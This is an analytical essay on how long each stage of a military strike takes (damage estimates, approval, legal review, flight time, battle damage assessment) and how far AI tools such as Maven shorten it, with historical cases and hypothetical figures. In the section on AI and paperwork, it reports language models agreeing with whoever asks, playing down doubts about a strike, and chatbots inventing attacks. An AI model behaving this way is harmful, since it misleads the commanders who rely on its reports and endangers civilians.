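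A fast answer can also look more reliable than it is. In the apartment example, the analyst got eight casualties by assuming six people per 1,000 square feet. If half the residents had fled, the formula would give four. If relatives from a bombed district had moved in and doubled the density, it would give 15. Software could produce any of these figures instantly, and a commander who sees only an "8" on a screen cannot tell that the population table predates the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting such an estimate as a precise casualty count.

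A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows the harm that a wrong assumption about a building's occupants can cause. Aircraft dropped one bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers. The bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know about the people inside, according to military documents described by Defense Daily. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if he or she had known about them.

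The staff made no informal damage estimate just before that attack, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 meters and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were present. A program could have produced an estimate in seconds. But if it had used the same information about civilians, its estimate would have been reassuringly low, and the method does not account for secondary explosions. Using a default population density for a residential building might have raised the estimate, but probably not to 100.

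At Minab the error came before any damage estimate. Under the 2015 method, analysts count civilians inside the target when civilians also use the site or when human shields are there. An analyst who trusted a record that labeled the school a military facility would therefore have no reason to count the children in it. Public accounts do not establish what estimate the staff made, if any. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, which better blast calculations cannot prevent.

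Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the software did the quick step of flagging old data, but people skipped the slower step of finding out what was at the site now. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review also blamed staffing cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

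Nobody knows how reliable the estimates are in ordinary cases. A 2018 study co-authored by Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian casualties, found that the military had never calibrated its method against the results of real strikes. The study noted that such a comparison might reveal overestimates as well as underestimates, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to attack. When Defense Daily asked in 2021 whether DCiDE had helped reduce civilian deaths, Lewis replied that "we don't really have an answer".

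## Human authorization and legal review

Once the staff have chosen a weapon and estimated the damage, they send the request to strike the launcher to whoever holds engagement authority. Many people who want faster targeting believe this step causes most of the delay. Benjamin Lambeth made that case in *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a RAND history of the 2001 air campaign in Afghanistan. He called the human factor "the principal rate-limiter" and found that although new sensors and networks had often cut the time data took to get from sensor to shooter to under ten minutes, slow approval often cancelled the gain.

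Approval involves several kinds of work. Staff have to reach the person with the authority, who may be asleep or on another call, and assemble the case, including images, the damage estimate and the evidence identifying the target. The approver then has to judge the case, usually with a lawyer's advice. If something is missing, the case goes back and staff have to redo some of the work.

The approver's judgment may take up little of the total approval time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that reaching the approver takes 10 minutes, assembling the case takes 15 and judging it takes 5, and that one in four submissions is returned and all three steps are repeated. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − 1/4), or 1.33, so approval takes 40 minutes on average, and the approver spends less than seven of them on judgment.

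### Kosovo: a veto for every government

NATO took an average of 14 days to approve a fixed target in 1999 because more than a dozen nations had a vote. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), a US Air Force officer's doctoral thesis on who controls air strikes, describes a committee of governments, any of which could veto a target.

Unanimity is slow even if every member is fairly quick. Suppose 13 governments each take a day on average to answer, with independent, memoryless delays as in the queueing example. If they all consider the target at once, the last answer arrives after 3.2 days on average. If they vote one after another, the average is 13 days. And if each government independently approves 95 percent of targets, only 51 percent are approved unanimously.

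Better target files would not have resolved the allies' main disagreement. Kometer found that the allies had no coherent strategy and used target approval as a substitute for one. They had ruled out ground troops and disagreed about how hard to hit Belgrade, so they argued about how to fight the war each time a target came up for approval.

A two-week approval also need not limit how many targets an air force hits. If the governments had approved ten targets a day, Little's law implies that 140 would have been under review at any time, and fixed targets such as bridges would still have been there when approval came. Serbian army units moved and hid, so the air operations center used a separate process for them called "flex targeting". Its staff tried to direct aircraft using live intelligence and checked the rules of engagement as they went.

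Time spent on approval protects civilians only if somebody uses it to check the facts. Approving a target took two weeks on average, but this did not prevent the campaign's worst diplomatic error. Intelligence officials looking for a Yugoslav arms agency in overhead imagery picked the Chinese embassy by mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, and their map did not show its new location. After a B-2 bombed it, NATO stopped bombing Belgrade for two weeks.

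### Afghanistan: asleep in another time zone

In Afghanistan, far fewer people had to approve targets, but they were a long way off. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld at first kept the final say on all "sensitive" targets, which included roads and electrical power. By the end of the second day he had passed most of that authority to General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command. In November, Franks got permission to pass it on to his director of operations.

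That changed the approver's rank, but the approver was still at Central Command's headquarters in Florida, eight time zones behind the air operations center in Saudi Arabia. Lambeth writes that the approvers were often asleep when the fighting was at its peak. Suppose one approver sleeps eight hours in every 24 and nobody wakes them. A third of the requests arrive during those hours and wait four hours on average, which adds 80 minutes to the average for all requests. That is longer than the entire hypothetical one-hour strike.

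British officials had to approve targets for American bombers flying from Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean. They eventually tired of the staff's calls at four in the morning and gave more authority to their own representative at Central Command.

Gathering the evidence for a strike could take longer than finding someone to decide on it. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Afghan warlord allied with the Americans, reported that a Taliban commander was using a house Dostum had once owned. A Predator drone found the house, and aircraft could have destroyed it within minutes. Central Command's intelligence director wanted a second source, so he faxed photographs to the region for Dostum to confirm. The photographs took three days to reach Dostum. He said it was the right house, but the Taliban had left.

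Lambeth considers three days excessive by any measure. He also gives a good reason for the check. Dostum had tried several times to call in American strikes on rival warlords, some of whom had US special forces with them. The wasted time went into delivering the photographs, which presumably took Dostum a few minutes to look at.

The most famous missed strike is harder to explain. Early in the campaign, a CIA Predator followed a convoy that might have been carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. In Lambeth's account, Franks was inclined to fire but held back after his lawyer warned that the convoy might be a ruse to make the Americans kill civilians. Headquarters called Rumsfeld, who approved the strike at once, but by then the man thought to be Omar had disappeared.

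Franks remembered it differently. According to Kometer, who compared the accounts, Franks wrote that the air operations center had been too slow to arrange an attack before the convoy reached Kandahar, and that the lawyer agreed to every target. The air commanders apparently never received a request to arrange one. They had jets 20 miles away and were trying to reach Franks for permission when, to their surprise, the Predator fired on his orders and blew up one of the vehicles on their screen.

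So the cause could have been legal doubt, the call to Washington, a lost message or a commander who could not be reached. Kometer could not fully reconcile the accounts and concluded that none of the decision-makers had complete information. Lambeth adds that Central Command's lawyer reportedly hesitated partly because of the ban on assassination and partly because the legal staff had never reviewed the Predator's missile as a weapon. He reasonably asks why nobody had settled those questions in the three weeks before the bombing began.

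Air operations staff reportedly believed they had found top Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders as many as ten times in the first six weeks but did not get clearance to strike in time. Faster clearance might not have killed ten leaders, because the staff could have misidentified the targets and even cleared strikes can fail, as all 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders did in 2003. Much of the evidence also comes from air officers who wanted the authority to clear strikes themselves, and Lambeth wrote his history for Central Command's air component. Still, the chief of the component's cell for urgent targets told Kometer that getting permission from Central Command was the team's biggest hurdle, and the British experience supports this.

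Logs don't record all of the delay, because air operations staff grew reluctant to propose targets that they expected Central Command to reject, and the requests they never made left no times to measure.

Faster communications made matters worse in one respect, because live drone video let senior officers in Florida and Washington follow individual strikes, and their staffs kept calling the front with questions. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who led a large ground operation in early 2002, had his staff post detailed reports several times a day to answer the questions in advance, and the callers "started backing off". The Maven Smart System gives many headquarters the same map at once, so senior officers could again be tempted to follow individual strikes.

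Lambeth criticizes Central Command for applying the rules from Florida instead of trusting the air operations center to do it. He does not object to the rules themselves. President George W. Bush wanted to avoid anything that looked like a war on Afghans or on Islam, and heavy civilian losses might have led Pakistan to close its airspace to American aircraft.

### Delegating, and clearing targets in advance

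Central Command had a better system for approving strikes by the time it invaded Iraq in 2003, and AI played no part in the improvement. Franks drew up a matrix showing, for each class of target, who could approve a strike and how much verification it needed. For Scud launchers in the western desert, officers below the air commander could approve strikes, and the crews of AWACS radar planes could often direct the attacks. The air staff had rehearsed in three exercises beforehand.

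In the 19 March attempt to kill Saddam Hussein, six and a half hours passed between a tip and the bombs. In the 7 April attempt, the Baghdad strike that Benitez timed at about an hour, Kometer counts only 45 minutes. The March decision went to the President and the National Security Council, while the April decision went no higher than Franks. But the March strike also required changing the war plan, and its aircraft had not taken off, while the April bomber was already in the air waiting for a task. The difference of almost six hours therefore doesn't measure how much time delegation saved.

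One approver could not have handled the volume anyway. The cell for urgent targets worked on more than 3,500 targets in the first 21 days, or about seven an hour around the clock. The officer in the queueing example could manage six an hour.

In the air war against the Islamic State, authority to approve strikes moved down the ranks more slowly. For the first year, any strike that might cause significant civilian casualties needed approval from a four-star headquarters in Florida, according to *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021), an Air and Space Forces Magazine article adapted from a later book by Lambeth. In September 2015, Central Command gave more of that authority to the task force commander in Kuwait, who passed it to one-star generals overseeing two "strike cells" in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later, the next commander extended it to colonels. Lambeth writes that there were not enough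 approvers to cover every hour of the day until then.

Lambeth thinks the slow start prolonged the war by two years or more. He gives no approval times from before and after the changes, and the range of permitted targets widened over the same period, so the effect of delegation alone is unknown.

General Hesterman, the air commander during that slow first year, saw a use for the delay. In Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Ramping Up Kinetics in OIR*, he says that by the time he left, the first report identifying the enemy on the ground had been wrong more than 100 times. Islamic State fighters often dressed like friendly Iraqi troops or pretended to be them. Some aircraft went home with their bombs while the Iraqis sorted out who was where, but the next aircraft to arrive could often strike the target. In such cases, the delay may have saved allied soldiers.

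Delegation can also leave a decision to people with less information. In 2001, American intelligence agencies refused to let some of their most sensitive material leave the continental United States, so headquarters in Florida often had more complete intelligence than the air operations center, whose staff did not know what they were missing. If Franks had delegated every decision to them, they would have decided sooner but sometimes with less evidence. An officer close to the fighting may also give less weight to diplomatic consequences, such as losing access to Pakistan's airspace.

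Two approvers may also apply the same rules differently. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion, compared shifts in the air operations center under American and British leaders. The British had tighter rules of engagement and weighed the risks again before they approved a strike. Fyfe found that their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. A few weeks of one war is a small sample, and the British may have dealt with different targets, but his result is some evidence that taking longer to judge a strike can be worthwhile.

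Advance clearance saves more time than delegation because nobody has to ask for approval when a target appears. Major General Daniel Leaf, who commanded a fighter wing in the Kosovo war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that timelines could fall to near zero if an aircraft is available and its pilot already has permission. But the approver decides without knowing what the situation will be at the time of the strike. For example, a commander might clear strikes on all missile launchers in an empty stretch of desert, and a family of herders might then camp there. Someone still has to check the area before firing and must have the authority to call off the strike.

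Clear rules of engagement save time because they replace case-by-case judgment, but the enemy can learn them. In 2001 the Americans banned attacks on mosques even when they knew that enemy troops were inside. Pilots could apply that rule in a second, but any Taliban commander who worked it out could shelter safely in a mosque. A more flexible rule would have closed the loophole but required phone calls for approval again.

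Checks after a strike can make up for some of the oversight lost through delegation. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) responds to New York Times reports that the air war against the Islamic State had been more indiscriminate than officials had acknowledged, including one strike that killed dozens of civilians. It proposes audits after strikes to deter people from getting around the checks. Audits don't delay strikes, and although they can't help people who have already been killed, they give a colonel with new authority a reason to use it carefully.

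### What the lawyer does

Air officers complained in 2001 that lawyers and staff were making decisions that belonged to the commander, but Lambeth found that the commander, Franks, always made them. If a proposed strike would be unlawful, the lawyer can suggest what might make it lawful, such as using a smaller bomb or taking another look at a courtyard. The commander can be more cautious than the lawyer advises and remains answerable for the result. According to ABC17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for minimizing civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use.

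Waiting for a lawyer's advice is worthwhile only if the advice is independent. US law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with the legal advice that the top military lawyers give the heads of their services. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (2026) describes the firing of the top Army and Air Force lawyers without stated cause, which the law did not prevent.

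Legal advice may take little time itself, but a doubtful answer can lengthen the chain by leading a commander to ask someone higher up. Advice can also shorten the chain, because a commander who hears from a trusted lawyer that a strike is lawful and within delegated authority has less reason to call Washington.

### Article 57 and the time it requires

The legal duty that bears most directly on speed is the duty to take precautions, best known from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. Legal review continues after approval because they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that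 the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind either country as a treaty. Both are still subject to customary law, the rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the main rules in Article 57 customary. The US government accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, which the Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes, but does not accept that every phrase of the Protocol reflects custom. This disagreement matters in borderline cases, but it would not excuse an American commander who made no attempt to verify a target.

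Neither the treaty nor customary law sets a number of minutes, because what is feasible depends on the situation. Many governments read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A pilot who sees a launcher raising its missile may have seconds to decide, while planners who have had a naval compound on file for years have time to check for a school.

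AI could raise the standard as well as help people meet it. Comparing old and new pictures of every site on a list of thousands was once too much work to require. If a program can do it overnight, commanders will find it harder to argue that it was not feasible.

### Is the restraint law or policy?

In "The Eighteenth Gap" (2021), Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden argue that Americans have come to confuse the law of war with stricter policy limits. For two decades, US forces fought insurgents and terrorists while controlling the air, and they could usually wait for more certainty before striking. Commanders adopted rules much stricter than the law of war. Pede and Hayden fear that soldiers trained under those rules, and a public used to them, now mistake them for the law. In a large war against an equal opponent, a commander who waits for near certainty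 before every strike could lose the battle. They want forces to train to the legal standard and keep the additional limits for wars that call for them.

The Afghan campaign supports part of this. The principle of proportionality does not forbid every attack that might kill a civilian. Policy required officers to brief Franks on every target where a strike might kill one, and preparing those briefings took a lot of time. But the policy served a war aim, and Bush would not have dropped it because a lawyer told him the law allowed more.

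In their work on decision-support systems, the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that the duty to take precautions depends on people thinking about a particular attack in its context. They argue that the speed and number of machine recommendations can leave too little room for that thinking. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly warns that when software turns a complicated assessment into a score and a threshold, a commander may drift toward the option the machine has already chosen.

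These positions conflict less than they seem to. Pede and Hayden are concerned with how strict the standard should be, while Dorsey and Bo want to ensure that a person really applies it. An army could drop the requirement to call headquarters and still require the officer on the spot to study the evidence. The positions do conflict when time is short, because Pede and Hayden worry most about a commander who hesitates and loses soldiers, while Dorsey and Bo worry most about one who accepts what a screen shows and kills civilians. Neither concern justifies keeping the three-day wait for Dostum's photographs.

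The pressure is greatest when the person responsible for a strike cannot inspect how the recommendation was produced. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must take responsibility for AI recommendations that he or she neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. Australia adopted a defense AI policy in March 2026, but according to the article, its principles do not yet give that commander a working standard.

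### AI and the paperwork

Language models are most useful for assembling the case. Katrina Manson told the radio program Fresh Air in March 2026 that Claude, the model inside Maven, speeds up the steps needed to get a target approved and can help with "everything short of sign-off". For the launcher, a model could collect the images and the damage estimate, find the applicable rules of engagement, draft the briefing, and warn the staff before the approver notices that the newest image is 90 days old.

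Manson told Hendrix that Central Command has said AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. The effect on approval times is unclear without knowing which processes these were. AI more plausibly sped up preparing a file than judging it.

The earlier example gives an idea of what is at stake. Reaching the approver takes 10 minutes, assembling the case 15 and judging it 5, and a quarter of submissions come back:

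| Change | One round (minutes) | Share sent back | Average approval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25% | 40 |
| The approver makes up his or her mind instantly | 25 | 25% | 33 |
| A delegated approver answers within a minute | 21 | 25% | 28 |
| AI assembles the case in 3 minutes | 18 | 25% | 24 |
| The same, with fewer gaps in the file | 18 | 10% | 20 |
| The same, with errors that the approver catches | 18 | 50% | 36 |
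| AI assembles the case, and judging takes 5 minutes longer | 23 | 25% | 31 |

On these figures, removing human judgment would save less time than any of the changes to the work around it, except where the AI's errors send half the files back. An approver who spends twice as long on each file because a machine wrote it still finishes nine minutes sooner than before. A military that wanted both speed and care could use some of the time saved on drafting to review each file for longer. Real figures could be quite different, and faster drafting would hardly matter if the approver needed an hour to judge each case.

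The table leaves out errors that the approver misses. A computer scientist who had advised Central Command told Manson that language models tend to agree with whoever is asking. An officer who asks for the case in favor of a strike will probably get a persuasive one, with the doubts played down. Officials told her that the military's chatbots check their answers for such biases before replying, but she had not seen this happen, and others in the military complained that chatbots had invented attacks. In Afghanistan, the approver was often thousands of miles away and depended on what others sent. If a model writes that material, the approver needs links to the original images and their dates, and perhaps a second draft that argues against the strike.

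Better evidence may also shorten the time people take to judge a strike. In 2002, Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that political leaders would have more confidence in a strike if the military could identify the target with more certainty. Doubts about what targets were caused much of the delay in Afghanistan. Franks was ready to approve an attack on a convoy near Mazar-i-Sharif if its passengers were all enemy fighters, but the staff could not establish whether they were, and the people dispersed. Better evidence might have helped in that case, though quicker approval would not have.

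There is much less evidence on AI in legal review. The Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments timed planning, not legal advice. Articles in The JAG Reporter, published by the Air Force's school for military lawyers, discuss how AI might transform a base legal office and warn that language models can disclose sensitive information to outsiders. An Air Force request for proposals, republished in G2Xchange's *SBIR Topic 12765*, seeks generative AI for a legal office in Washington and describes the office's work as labor-intensive and prone to delays. That work is largely military justice, where a lawyer has days to find a citation the AI invented, whereas a lawyer advising on a strike against a launcher has minutes and often needs a fact about the target more than a faster search of the law.

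## Flight time and damage assessment

Once a strike is approved, the time to impact depends mainly on how far the weapon is from the target. Major General Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if an aircraft is 20 minutes from the target, no data link will bring the kill chain down to nine minutes. Faster computing can't shorten that flight either. It also can't do much to speed up damage assessment, because someone has to wait for a clear view of the target after the explosion to find out whether the strike worked.

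### The 20-minute missile

Benitez writes that a cruise missile flying at Mach 1, the speed of sound, takes 20 minutes to travel 200 miles, which is roughly right. Mach 1 is about 1,225 kilometers an hour in mild air at sea level and about 1,060 in the cold air 11 kilometers up. At those speeds, the flight takes 16 to 18 minutes if Benitez means ordinary miles and 18 to 21 minutes if Benitez means nautical miles. A Tomahawk is slower, at about 880 kilometers an hour, and would need 22 minutes for ordinary miles or 25 for nautical miles.

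Any of these flights alone takes longer than Jumper's "single-digit minutes". Long flights have become more common because good air defenses force aircraft to stay farther from their targets. Benitez wrote in 2017 that the US Air Force was building up a stock of about 25,000 weapons designed for use from a distance, including 5,000 cruise missiles.

A missile five times as fast would cut the 20 minutes to four. Benitez doubts that such weapons will solve the problem, because they take years to develop, cost a lot and may have to carry less. Their value also depends on how quickly the staff can fire. If the launcher stays in the open for 30 minutes after the first image, the staff must fire within 10 minutes for the slower missile to arrive in time, or within 26 minutes for the faster one. In the invented one-hour strike, the work before the flight takes 32 minutes even with tenfold faster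 detection, so the launcher would escape either missile.

Moving the launch point closer shortens flight time as effectively as a faster engine. A Mach 1 missile fired from 40 miles away also arrives in four minutes.

### Being close already

An armed drone already watching the launcher nearly eliminates flight time. By 2003 the US Air Force could match images from a Predator with coordinates in less than a minute, and the operator could fire a Hellfire missile almost at once. Most of the time saved came from the drone's position.

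Staying close to every possible target takes a lot of aircraft. A jet that flies at 800 kilometers an hour can reach any point within 133 kilometers in ten minutes. Covering all of Iran with overlapping circles of that size would take about 36 jets in the air at all times. With drones that fly at 180 kilometers an hour, it would take about 700. An air force needs far fewer if it knows roughly where the launchers are, so better intelligence can indirectly shorten the flight by helping commanders decide where to keep aircraft waiting.

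After a crew arrives, it still has to find the target. Leaf took part in two training flights shortly after the Kosovo war. In one, British Harrier pilots followed step-by-step spoken directions from a large landmark to a small one, and needed about ten minutes just to see the target. In the other, a rudimentary data link gave F-16 pilots the target's heading, distance, elevation and description, and they saw and attacked it in less than a minute.

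Two flights with different pilots and aircraft are limited evidence, but they suggest a saving of nine minutes without AI, half of what tenfold faster detection saved in the hypothetical strike. The Air Force got a similar gain in Afghanistan by sending live Predator video straight to AC-130 gunships. The crews studied the area on the way and could open fire on arrival instead of first making a couple of passes. *Iran war 'accelerated' key tanker connectivity upgrades, top Air Force officials say* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the war also sped up work on communications, including connectivity upgrades for tanker aircraft.

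Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is at least a 400-fold speedup, though it combines the effects of the software and the link that carries the message. But the intelligence concerned threats to the aircraft, and Conley's claim was that it kept crews alive (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A pilot who learns of a missile battery in time can fly around it, which may make the flight longer.

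### Launching first and deciding on the way

A force can launch a weapon earlier if it can redirect the weapon in flight. Staff can then fire after the first detection and finish identifying the target while the weapon is on its way. The Tomahawk Block IV, which the US Navy fielded in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets operators send it to a new target in flight. In 2016 the Navy declared ready a glide weapon that can also receive new instructions in flight and hit moving targets.

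Benitez proposed a new sequence to match: find, fix, fire, finish and feedback. "Fire" means committing the weapon, and "finish" means striking the target with approval. The place of "fire" in the sequence depends on the weapon. A conventional bomb can be released only after the target has been located, while a missile with its own sensors can launch after "find", locate the target itself and signal that it is ready for approval.

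Launching before approval can save at most the flight time. In the invented strike with faster detection, an aircraft that took off when the request went to the approver would cut the total from 42 minutes to 32, because the ten-minute flight would overlap with the 20 minutes of approval. The aircraft would have to circle until the answer came. A missile usually can't wait as long, so its launch sets a deadline for approval. In the queueing example, approval takes 20 minutes on average, but 37 percent of answers take longer, so that share of Benitez's missiles would arrive before the decision.

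Commanders have to decide in advance what happens to those missiles. They can redirect them to another approved target or crash them somewhere empty, which wastes an expensive weapon. If a missile strikes by default when nobody answers, the strike was in effect approved at launch.

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It relaxes the deadline because it can circle while it looks for a target. It also carries the sensor and the weapon together, so nobody has to pass coordinates to a second crew or talk a pilot onto the target. Someone still has to identify the target and approve the attack. If the operator does both while watching through the drone's camera, no handover is needed, but the decision still comes shortly before impact. If the drone picks its own target, a commander has decided before launch what it may attack, where and for how long.

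Approving attacks in advance means deciding with less information. In the region with 10,000 vehicles, analysts could discard most of the detector's false alerts. A swarm of munitions that used the same detector and was allowed to attack every vehicle it flagged would hit more than two other vehicles for every launcher.

### What Ukrainian drones do by themselves

Most of the AI in Ukraine's attack drones takes over late in the flight. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it over a radio link, which Russian jammers often break close to the target. With "last-mile" targeting, the pilot clicks on the target while the picture is still good, and the drone keeps flying toward it after the link fails. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to focus tracking in a digital camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging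 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes such functions as standalone software that manufacturers can fit to different drones.

AI helps a drone hit its target more often but doesn't make it fly faster, according to The Decoder's report on the CSIS study. Needing fewer attempts can save a lot of time. For example, if each attempt takes ten minutes and the hit rate rises from one in five to four in five, the average time to a hit falls from 50 minutes to 12.5.

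The pilot decides to attack before the drone's final approach, so the decision may be slightly out of date by the time the drone hits. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its last 500 meters in 18 seconds. If the link is lost and a civilian car pulls up beside the target during that time, nobody can call off the attack.

Target lock can also fail. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In 2024 and early 2025, Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine-learning drones and expanded their use of fiber-optic ones instead.

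By July 2026 autonomous attack drones were hitting Russian supply lines in large numbers, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Autonomy has also spread to air defense, where The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes an interceptor from the Ukrainian start-up MaXon. An operator selects an incoming Shahed, a one-way attack drone, and authorizes the engagement. The system then guides the interceptor toward the Shahed, identifies it and homes in. Another company, SkyFall, is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. That would remove the wait for an operator, but would require deciding in advance what counts as an attack. These advances may eventually let one pilot oversee several missions, which would allow more interceptions in the same period even if each one took just as long.

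CSIS had found no system on the battlefield that carried out the whole kill chain alone, but that may no longer hold. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report, disputed by Ukraine, of strikes by fully autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. It is unclear whether the drones in that attack chose their own targets.

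### Finding out whether the strike worked

According to Just Security's *What Counts as a Win*, battle damage assessment must determine what physical damage the strike did, whether the target can still do its job, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. For the launcher, the staff want to know whether the truck is wrecked, whether its crew could still fire the missile, and how many other launchers the unit has left. They then recommend striking again or moving on.

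A picture may show within minutes whether a strike damaged its target. Finding out whether the target still works often takes other evidence. If a radar goes silent after a strike, it may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. It often takes weeks to confirm whether a bomb hit the right building, whether an underground facility is out of action, or who was inside.

Damage assessments can be wrong even when the pictures are good. In Kosovo, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and film from their gun cameras seemed to prove it. Months later, a team on the ground confirmed hits on 93 tanks and found only 26 completely destroyed. The Serbs had used decoys and moved equipment at night. Software that counted explosions in the same film would have finished within seconds, but it would probably have made the same mistake.

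Damage assessment has to wait until a sensor gets a picture of the target. Smoke from burning fuel can hide a truck from an ordinary camera for hours. If the smoke takes two hours to clear and satellites pass every 96 minutes, the first clear picture comes an average of 168 minutes after the strike, or later if there is cloud. If an analyst then needs 20 minutes to compare it with an older picture and software needs one second, the software shortens the time from strike to finished assessment by about 11 percent. Radar satellites can see through the smoke, but a radar image may not show whether the missile on the truck would still work.

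A drone that stays after the strike can see the damage once the smoke thins. But the staff may want to send it to search for the next target instead.

### Assessment in the Iran campaign

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or 19 an hour. If assessing the damage to each one took a drone half an hour, about ten drones would have had to be over targets day and night, not counting flights between targets. Satellites reduce the drone time needed because one image can cover several targets.

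The Washington Times (2026) reported in late March that the United States was using MQ-9 Reaper drones, which can circle a building and view it from several angles. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told the newspaper that this works well with air superiority "and a willingness to lose some drones". Parts of Iran were still highly contested. Drones made up 25 of the 42 US aircraft lost or damaged (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*).

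The Pentagon has not said how large the backlog of strikes awaiting assessment was at any time. On 2 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that assessment would take some time and that its results would be used in the next round of targeting, according to Janes. In April Caine said that US and partner forces had attacked about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories. Analysts warned that comprehensive assessments were not complete, and one told DefenseScoop (2026) to treat the figures "with real skepticism".

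Describing a factory as "attacked" gives little information about what it can still do. By May, Iran had restarted some drone production and was replacing missile sites and launchers faster than the US had estimated, according to a CNN report described in the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu* (2026). The Pentagon criticized CNN's coverage as favorable to Iran. If the report is right, the strikes may have done the physical damage that officials described but disrupted production for less time than they expected.

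Damage assessment can also take a long time when there are few targets. US forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and 18 days later the intelligence agencies had not finished their assessment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intel community’s ‘final’ assessment on Iran strikes* (2025). Nine months after the strikes, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said his inspectors would have to return before they could establish what had survived. One unresolved question was the location of about 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium, which pictures of collapsed tunnels cannot show.

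AI could still help with much of the routine work. A program could compare pictures taken before and after a strike and sort thousands of sites into wrecked, untouched and unclear, so that analysts could concentrate on the unclear ones. The Pentagon has not published times or error rates for assessments with and without such tools.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, the specialist in civilian casualties, says that checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. Without such checks, a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If recognition software mistakes a dummy for a launcher and a missile destroys it, the strike still counts as a success in a record of targets struck.

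### When to strike again

A commander who cannot wait for an assessment may order a second strike just in case. Suppose 100 launchers each take one missile, which destroys its target 70 percent of the time:

| What the commander does | Missiles used | Needless second strikes | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strikes twice | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Strikes every launcher again at once | 200 | 70 | 9 |
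| Waits for a perfect assessment, while half the surviving launchers escape | 115 | 0 | 20 |
| Gets an instant assessment that is wrong one time in ten | 134 | 7 | 11 |

On these figures, a quick assessment with some errors avoids nine-tenths of the needless strikes and is more useful than a perfect one that comes too late. Bridges, however, stay in place, so a commander could wait for the better assessment and lose only time.

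Needless repeat strikes use aircraft that could have attacked something else. They can also kill neighbors and rescuers who may have reached the wreck after the first strike, so the staff cannot safely reuse the damage estimate from that strike.

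## Targets per day and the time left to review each one

After a strike, the Maven Smart System can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association. People still have to decide which targets to attack. Officials and companies tend to describe AI's effect on this work with a single number, such as 1,000 targets a day or 20 people in place of 2,000. Some of these numbers measure latency, some throughput and some staff saved, and people who repeat them often confuse these measures. Calculating how long anyone spends reviewing a target also requires knowing how many people reviewed targets and when they started.

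### Twenty people in place of 2,000

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that a cell of about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven during these exercises, in which soldiers practice finding targets, choosing among them and assigning them to firing units. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

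This is a claim about saving staff. If the two cells handled the same number of targets at the same speed, neither throughput nor latency improved. The 2003 cell worked on about seven targets an hour, so if half of its 2,000 people were on duty at any time, each target took about 144 hours of labor. Ten people on duty could keep the same pace with 1.4 hours of labor per target. A commander could use the staff saved to process more targets or to have more people review each one.

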